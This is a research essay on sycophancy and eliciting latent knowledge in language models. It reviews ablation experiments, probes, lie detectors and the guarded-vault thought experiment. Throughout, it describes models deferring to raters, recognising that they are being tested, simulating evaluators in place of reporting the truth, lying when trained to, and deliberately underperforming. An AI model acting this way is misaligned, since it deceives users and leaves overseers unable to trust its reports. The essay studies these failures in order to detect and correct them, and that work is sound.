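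*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering GPT-OSS-20b, an open OpenAI model, with sparse autoencoder features related to sycophancy made it more likely to recognise that it was being tested, which is a different behaviour from agreement. One might expect this if sycophancy and test awareness both depend on information about a judge. But features related to scheming had a similar effect, so the cause may be something broader that the two sets of features share.

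A stricter test would check whether the transferred effect fits the rater. Suppose an experimenter derives a direction from medical questions by comparing a rater who can check references with one who can't. Setting that direction to the second rater's value while the model summarises a legal case should make the model less careful about references. If the summary only gets shorter or stranger, the direction probably doesn't encode a model of the rater.

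*THESIS-MoE* (2026) reports some of the strongest quantitative evidence for localization. It studied three mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, and compared matched prompts with and without a stated belief. Interventions that acted only where the model showed sycophancy removed up to 90% of the effect of that belief, and the study used tests of general knowledge and reasoning to check for damage. It concludes that sycophancy lies in identifiable parts of the network. That may be right for deference to a stated belief, but the same result would appear in the first row of the invented example, so it doesn't show whether the rater affects other answers.

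### What is lost, and what comes back?

If a model uses information about the rater, removing that information should worsen its performance. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic researchers steered Claude Fable 5 against its representation of the grader during training. This changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward, so the representation may have been helping it to score well. Steering with the same strength in a random direction would show how much of the drop in reward came from general disruption.

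*Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) suggests a gentler method of removal. Its probes learned to recognise a user's demographic group from scripted introductions, some of which contained no demographic information. Steering towards this "no information" class aims for a state that can occur in ordinary conversation, while setting a direction to zero may produce one that can't. The same approach could work for raters if the neutral class consisted of prompts that don't mention a judge.

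Nobody appears to have tested how quickly sycophancy returns after its direction is ablated. The experimenter would delete the direction from every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream, then reward the model for agreeing with a rater and count the training steps until agreement returns to its old level. A fast return would suggest that useful parts of the mechanism survived, but it wouldn't identify them. The experimenter would learn more by checking whether hedging and omissions also started to depend on the rater again, even though nobody had rewarded them.

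The speed at which sycophancy returns also needs a comparison. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) found that training a model to follow a set of rules slowed its later learning of a behaviour that broke one of them, but the slowdown was about as large when the earlier training left that rule out. A sycophancy experiment should therefore retrain a copy with a random direction removed, and a copy that never learned to seek approval.

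### Confounds and controls

Adapting to a reader is often legitimate. A pharmacist and a worried patient should get different explanations, and Yan and colleagues point out that suppressing a model's response to age could remove suitable recommendations for children. To control for this, experimenters can decide in advance which parts of an answer may vary with the rater. The nurse's answer can use simpler words for one rater than for another, but a warning about a drug interaction shouldn't disappear because the rater dislikes bad news or wouldn't notice. Raters who differ only in whether they can check the answer are especially useful, because that difference doesn't justify changing the facts.

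If the ablation in the invented example had cut differences to 5% on agreement items and 4% on the others, it might have removed a shared rater model, or it might have damaged the language model so that it gave everyone bland answers. To tell which, the experimenter should check that the language model still responds to changes that have nothing to do with the rater, such as a request for a hundred words instead of three hundred. They should also ablate random directions that do equal damage to ordinary text, as a second check. Yan and colleagues found that their ablation lowered accuracy on MMLU exam questions by at most 2.8 points, but multiple-choice accuracy wouldn't reveal bland writing.

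The information may also survive in another direction, as it did when Fel and colleagues penalised an image network for using the background. Yan and colleagues didn't test whether a probe could still recover the user's apparent identity after their ablation. An experimenter should fit new probes to the ablated model, including non-linear ones, at every later layer, and compare them with probes trained on shuffled labels. If the new probes can still identify the rater and the answers still differ, the ablation was incomplete. If the answers no longer differ, the model still has the information but has stopped using it for those answers.

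A test that finds no effect may have been too weak to show one. Buchan's model was hardly sycophantic unless he asked it to act as a friend, so under his other prompts even a perfect ablation would have had little visible effect. The intervention can also be too weak. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that probes could detect signs of a test in the activations of open models, but changing behaviour took a strong intervention spread over several layers.

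The best protection against a misleading null result is to test the method on a model known to have the property in question. Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. Their method nearly always identified the versions trained to please the grader and the leadership. The version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four evaluations, which the researchers attribute to weaker training and the original model's existing bias. A study of human raters would need a similar model, trained to please a rater with known beliefs, before a null result meant much.

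The experiment would also need enough items to rule out small changes. In the invented example, differences on the 400 other items fell by one point. If we treat the two runs as independent samples, the 95% interval for that change ranges from a rise of about 4.5 points to a fall of about 6.5. This clearly rules out a fall from 20% to 4%, but not a fall to 15%.

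## Would a model without its sycophancy direction report what it knows?

Even a perfect deletion of the sycophancy direction would remove only the model's deference to stated opinions. The model might still not report what it represents as true, because that depends on how it answers when nobody states an opinion. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge concerns how a model produces those answers, and why they could differ from what it represents as true even if people never reward a false answer.

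### The guarded vault

Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after a given sequence of actions. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out the sequence whose video looks best to them. Many sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people have to rely on the video. One such sequence might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera.

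An AI that correctly predicts this video has probably represented the theft somewhere, because the picture is the reason the camera will still show a diamond. People therefore add a reporter, a second output that reads the AI's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" They train it on simple scenarios where they are sure what happened, and hope it will also answer correctly in scenarios where they can't tell.

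The direct translator converts the AI's variables into human terms. If the AI represents what is at each point in space, the translator searches those points for the diamond and reports its location. The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video, and answers with what a person would conclude from them.

The two reporters fit the training answers equally well if people judge every scenario correctly. If people make mistakes, the human simulator fits better because it reproduces them.

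More accurate training answers would expose some reporters that simulate people, but not all. Christiano and colleagues consider having a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then record what happened. The operator might exploit one of a hundred software flaws while the observers think to check only three. A reporter that simulates those observers would make errors in training, but one that simulates a person who checks all hundred would not. That second reporter would fail only when the AI exploits something no person understands, and those are the cases where people most need an honest reporter.

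### Deference added to either reporter

The removable-layer view suggests a hopeful argument. Suppose a chat model is a direct translator with deference added. The scores *t* and *y* work as in the earlier examples, and the claim is now that the diamond is in the vault. Let *u* be 1 if the user says they believe the claim, −1 if they say they disbelieve it, and 0 if they state no view:

*y* = *t* + 2*u*

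Deleting the term 2*u* leaves *y* = *t*, which is an honest answer.

But training could also have produced a human simulator with the same addition. Let *j* be 1 if a human judge would conclude from the visible evidence that the claim is true, and −1 if they would conclude that it is false. The score is then

*y* = *j* + 2*u*

When the judge is right, *j* equals *t*, so the two models give the same answers whatever the user says. Their deference terms are also identical. In both models, a probe can separate conversations with a stated belief from those without one, adding to the term makes the model agree more, and deleting it ends the deference and changes nothing else. Even if the term met every condition for a removable module, deleting it would still leave the second model with *y* = *j*.

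In the vault, the thief has taken the diamond, but the rater believes from the picture that it is still there, so *t* = −1 and *j* = 1. The rater asks whether the diamond is there without stating a view, so *u* = 0. The table also shows what happens if a user says they suspect a theft (*u* = −1), although the visible evidence still suggests the diamond is safe.

| Vault case | Translator with deference | Simulator with deference |
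|---|---|---|
| No stated view, before deletion | *y* = −1, "gone" | *y* = 1, "safe" |
| No stated view, after deletion | *y* = −1, "gone" | *y* = 1, "safe" |
| User suspects theft, before deletion | *y* = −3, "gone" | *y* = −1, "gone" |
| User suspects theft, after deletion | *y* = −1, "gone" | *y* = 1, "safe" |

Deleting the term does not change the false answer to the rater's question, because that answer never involved deference. In the last case, deleting it makes the simulator worse, because the simulator had given the right answer only by deferring to a suspicious user.

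Deleting *j* as well wouldn't help, because the simulator's correct answers to ordinary questions also come from *j*. Making this model honest would require finding *t* and connecting it to the answer in place of *j*.

### Questions with an answer key

Sycophancy experiments usually vary *u* on questions where *t* and *j* are likely to be equal. For example, Chen and colleagues used exam questions with known answers, which a well-informed rater could also have answered. Comparing the model's answers with and without a stated opinion isolates 2*u* because the rest of the score, whether *t* or *j*, cancels.

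Questions about popular misconceptions rule out the crudest human simulators, which repeat what most people believe. But a model that answers that nobody knows where fortune cookies originated could still be giving the answer a careful rater would accept after looking it up. To distinguish a human simulator from a model that reports what it knows, an experiment needs questions that even the rater it might be simulating would get wrong. One way to create such questions is to change what the rater can check, as in the proposed tests for pervasive rater modelling.

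Common ways of measuring a model's beliefs have the same limitation. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's default belief as what the ordinary assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. It samples five answers to each question and drops the questions on which the assistant disagrees with the known truth. This works for studying models that contradict themselves while playing a role, but a human simulator would consistently say that the diamond is safe. That answer would count as its default belief, and an experimenter who knew about the theft would drop the question.

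*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) asks a model a question neutrally, then repeats it under pressure. If the answer changes, it is treated as a candidate lie and another model reviews it. A human simulator would give the same false answer both times, so its answer would never become a candidate.

Their results also suggest that a detector for one kind of dishonesty may miss others. They trained models to recognise their own lies in half of the categories of lies and tested them on the rest. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the categories used in training but reached only about 0.70 to 0.75 on the others. Detectors trained on some forms of sycophancy worked reasonably well on other forms, while detectors trained on other lies nearly always missed deliberate underperformance. However, the sycophancy labels were unreliable, partly because some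 answers had changed at random. It is also disputed whether sycophancy is lying.

### What survives in models trained to answer falsely

Some evidence supports the hopeful argument. Pandey found that models can register an error while agreeing with it, so deference doesn't always erase the information that a claim is false. But his examples were claims that a rater could check, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Such examples can't distinguish a signal that a claim is false from a signal that a rater would reject it. Stronger evidence has to come from models whose training led them to give answers that systematically differ from the truth.

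In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built such models by fine-tuning eight base models on each of 12 sets of questions. The models learned to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a particular mistake when "Bob" appeared. For addition problems, for example, the mistake was to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

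The researchers then trained linear probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. In Alice's prompts, the truth and the model's answer coincide, so a probe could learn to track either one, much as training could produce either reporter. They scored the probes by how much of a performance gap they recovered:

gap recovered = (probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

On Bob's hardest questions, the best method had an average AUROC of 0.79. The floor was 0.53, from a probe trained on Bob's answers, and the ceiling was 0.87, from a probe trained on the correct answers in Alice's prompts. The method recovered 75% of the gap between them, and 89% when the questions were no harder than those used in training.

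A simple probe could often find the correct answer even when the model gave a false one. Probes on middle layers usually tracked the truth, while those on later layers sometimes tracked the model's output. Performance also varied between subjects, and the best method recovered only 40% of the gap on science exam questions.

This result may not extend to the vault, for two reasons. Mallen and colleagues needed questions with known answers to score their probes, so their "hard" questions were things like sums with larger numbers, not questions beyond human ability. Their models had also learned to give correct answers to Alice, so training favored keeping the truth available. A human simulator might never have been rewarded for the truth in a case where people would get it wrong. The vault AI needs to represent the theft to predict the video, but a probe trained on easy cases may not find that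 representation.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) describes a closer analogue of the vault. Models learn to predict several measurements, including on untrusted examples where tampering may have falsified them. The task is to recover what really happened after training only on examples with reliable measurements. Mallen and colleagues note that this design doesn't use fine-tuning to teach the model the true answers.

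Mallen and colleagues also tested a way to flag suspicious answers without finding the truth. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* recasts the vault problem as telling a diamond that is still there from one that only appears to be. Mallen and colleagues modelled the usual pattern of probe outputs on Alice's easy questions and looked for departures from it. This method distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. In the vault, an anomaly detector would probably have to examine how the AI predicts the video. The human simulator's reasoning would be normal, since it draws the same conclusion from a picture of a diamond as from a real one.

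### Better elicitation, harder tests

Later experiments have recovered other kinds of hidden knowledge. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The word never appeared in the training data or the prompt. Both questioning the model and examining its activations could reveal it. But the model needed the word to produce its hints, whereas a human simulator doesn't need to use the AI's representation of the theft.

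*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) studied models that were not built for such an experiment. Three leading Chinese open-weight models scored below 30% for honesty on censored topics, and two elicitation techniques raised their scores considerably. This is good evidence that ordinary training can suppress knowledge without destroying it. The researchers could measure the improvement because the correct answers were already known.

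In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), the best methods were prompts that encourage honesty and fine-tuning on general examples of not deceiving people. These may work on a model that states things it represents as false, but they would be less reliable against a human simulator, which could fit every example of honesty that people can verify.

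Success on models trained to lie can also be hard to interpret. *Did you lie?*, by Cooney, Africa and Irving, found that many such models do not verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. Fine-tuning might have changed a model's beliefs or taught it to give a false answer by reflex. Cooney and colleagues built 13 models whose hidden beliefs they could verify in the models' written reasoning. These models are a better test of lie detection, but the test still depends on the belief appearing in that reasoning.

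A model can have knowledge that its human judges lack, and researchers can sometimes recover it without the judges' help. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports perhaps the most encouraging result, on a task where a model outperformed people. Five annotators gave perfectly consistent labels, but only 60% were correct on the test questions. An elicitation method that used no human labels reached 80%, as high as training on the correct labels. Prompting with the human labels and commercial post-training both failed to draw out all of the model's ability.

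The method looks for answers that are consistent and help predict one another. A human judge's mistaken beliefs can also be consistent, so the method could recover them instead of the truth if the model represents them more prominently. It failed when the target was a preference for poems that mention the sun, a concept the model had no reason to pick out.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested for this kind of failure. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a correct and an incorrect solution to each maths problem, and sometimes added that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. The added opinion made elicitation methods less accurate. On a set of political statements, most methods picked up political leaning when the prompt asked for factual accuracy. No method was reliable across all their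 tests, not even those trained on easy questions with known answers. A character's opinion is closer to *u* than to *j*, but a method that mistakes an opinion in the prompt for the truth could easily make the same mistake with an opinion the model has inferred.

There is some evidence that models represent truth and human belief separately. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compared falsehoods that people in a given era believed with falsehoods they didn't. The direction separating the two was nearly at right angles to the direction for truth. This suggests that a probe could in principle distinguish *t* from *j*, though the truth direction may partly track how likely or coherent a statement is. The result doesn't show whether the model normally uses *t* or *j* to answer.

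### Does training favour the honest reporter?

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the two reporters. An honest answer is the one the agent itself considers most probable. An evaluation simulator gives the answer the evaluator, human or not, considers most probable.

They prove two results about agents that respond optimally to every change in their environment. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every such agent is an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a simulator, provided the training method doesn't favor some equally capable agents over others.

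Raters who favour answers that match the user's view make a learnable mistake, so sycophancy is a sign that real training meets the first condition. But a model needs only the term 2*u* to copy that mistake. Suppose raters grade 1,000 answers and misjudge 130 of them, 100 because the answers match the user's stated view and 30 because the evidence misleads the raters. A reporter that gives *t* disagrees with the ratings 130 times, one that gives *t* + 2*u* disagrees 30 times, and one that gives *j* + 2*u* never disagrees. Only the 30 misleading cases push training towards *j*. Real networks are not perfectly optimal, so they might leave those cases unfitted or handle them with a few narrow rules.

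The removable-layer view therefore holds only if most of the raters' mistakes follow simple patterns, such as favoring agreement. On the rival view, raters make many different mistakes that a single model of the rater can predict. Canavan and colleagues cite work by Wen and colleagues (2025) in which RLHF made models more convincing to people without making them more accurate. This supports the concern about raters' mistakes behind the rival view, though a model could also become more convincing by learning separate habits.

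The second theorem is less discouraging, because real training methods do favor some functions over others. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that neural networks tend to learn simple functions first. Strong models trained on a weaker model's answers also avoid some of its errors, perhaps because the intended task is simpler for them than the weaker model's mistakes. But they still reproduce other errors, and the paper singles out sycophancy as a simple habit that imperfect feedback encourages.

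Christiano and colleagues explain why simplicity might not favour the direct translator. The human simulator has to represent how people reason, while the translator only needs a dictionary from the AI's concepts to human ones. But that dictionary may grow as the AI's picture of the world becomes larger and stranger, while the representation of human reasoning stays the same size. Training on human writing also gives a language model some of what it needs to simulate people.

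Rewarding reporters that use less computation could favour the translator, which can reuse what the AI has already computed. Christiano and colleagues consider this more promising, but find cases where the simulator could answer sooner. For example, a thief might tamper with the camera first and take the diamond only if nobody will notice. Once the tampering succeeds, people will believe the diamond is safe whether or not the thief takes it, so the simulator could answer before the thief's choice is settled.

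Harris and colleagues try to use a model's ability to simulate its judge. During training, they describe the evaluator's weaknesses in the prompt, and afterwards they describe a better evaluator. If the model simulates a judge who can't be fooled, then *j* equals *t* and its answers should be honest. They tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, which had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. Each description included how much the evaluator rewarded agreement, which they call its suggestibility. When they described an evaluator with no suggestibility, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% after training without descriptions. The results varied widely, and the model failed to learn the intended behaviour in three of the nine training runs.

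The test was also easier than it sounds. Rejecting a wrong sum earned a reward of 1, while accepting it earned a reward equal to the evaluator's suggestibility, which ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 in training. Evaluators with a suggestibility below 1 therefore rewarded the honest answer more. In the vault, no rater could have rewarded the honest answer, because none could see that the diamond was gone.
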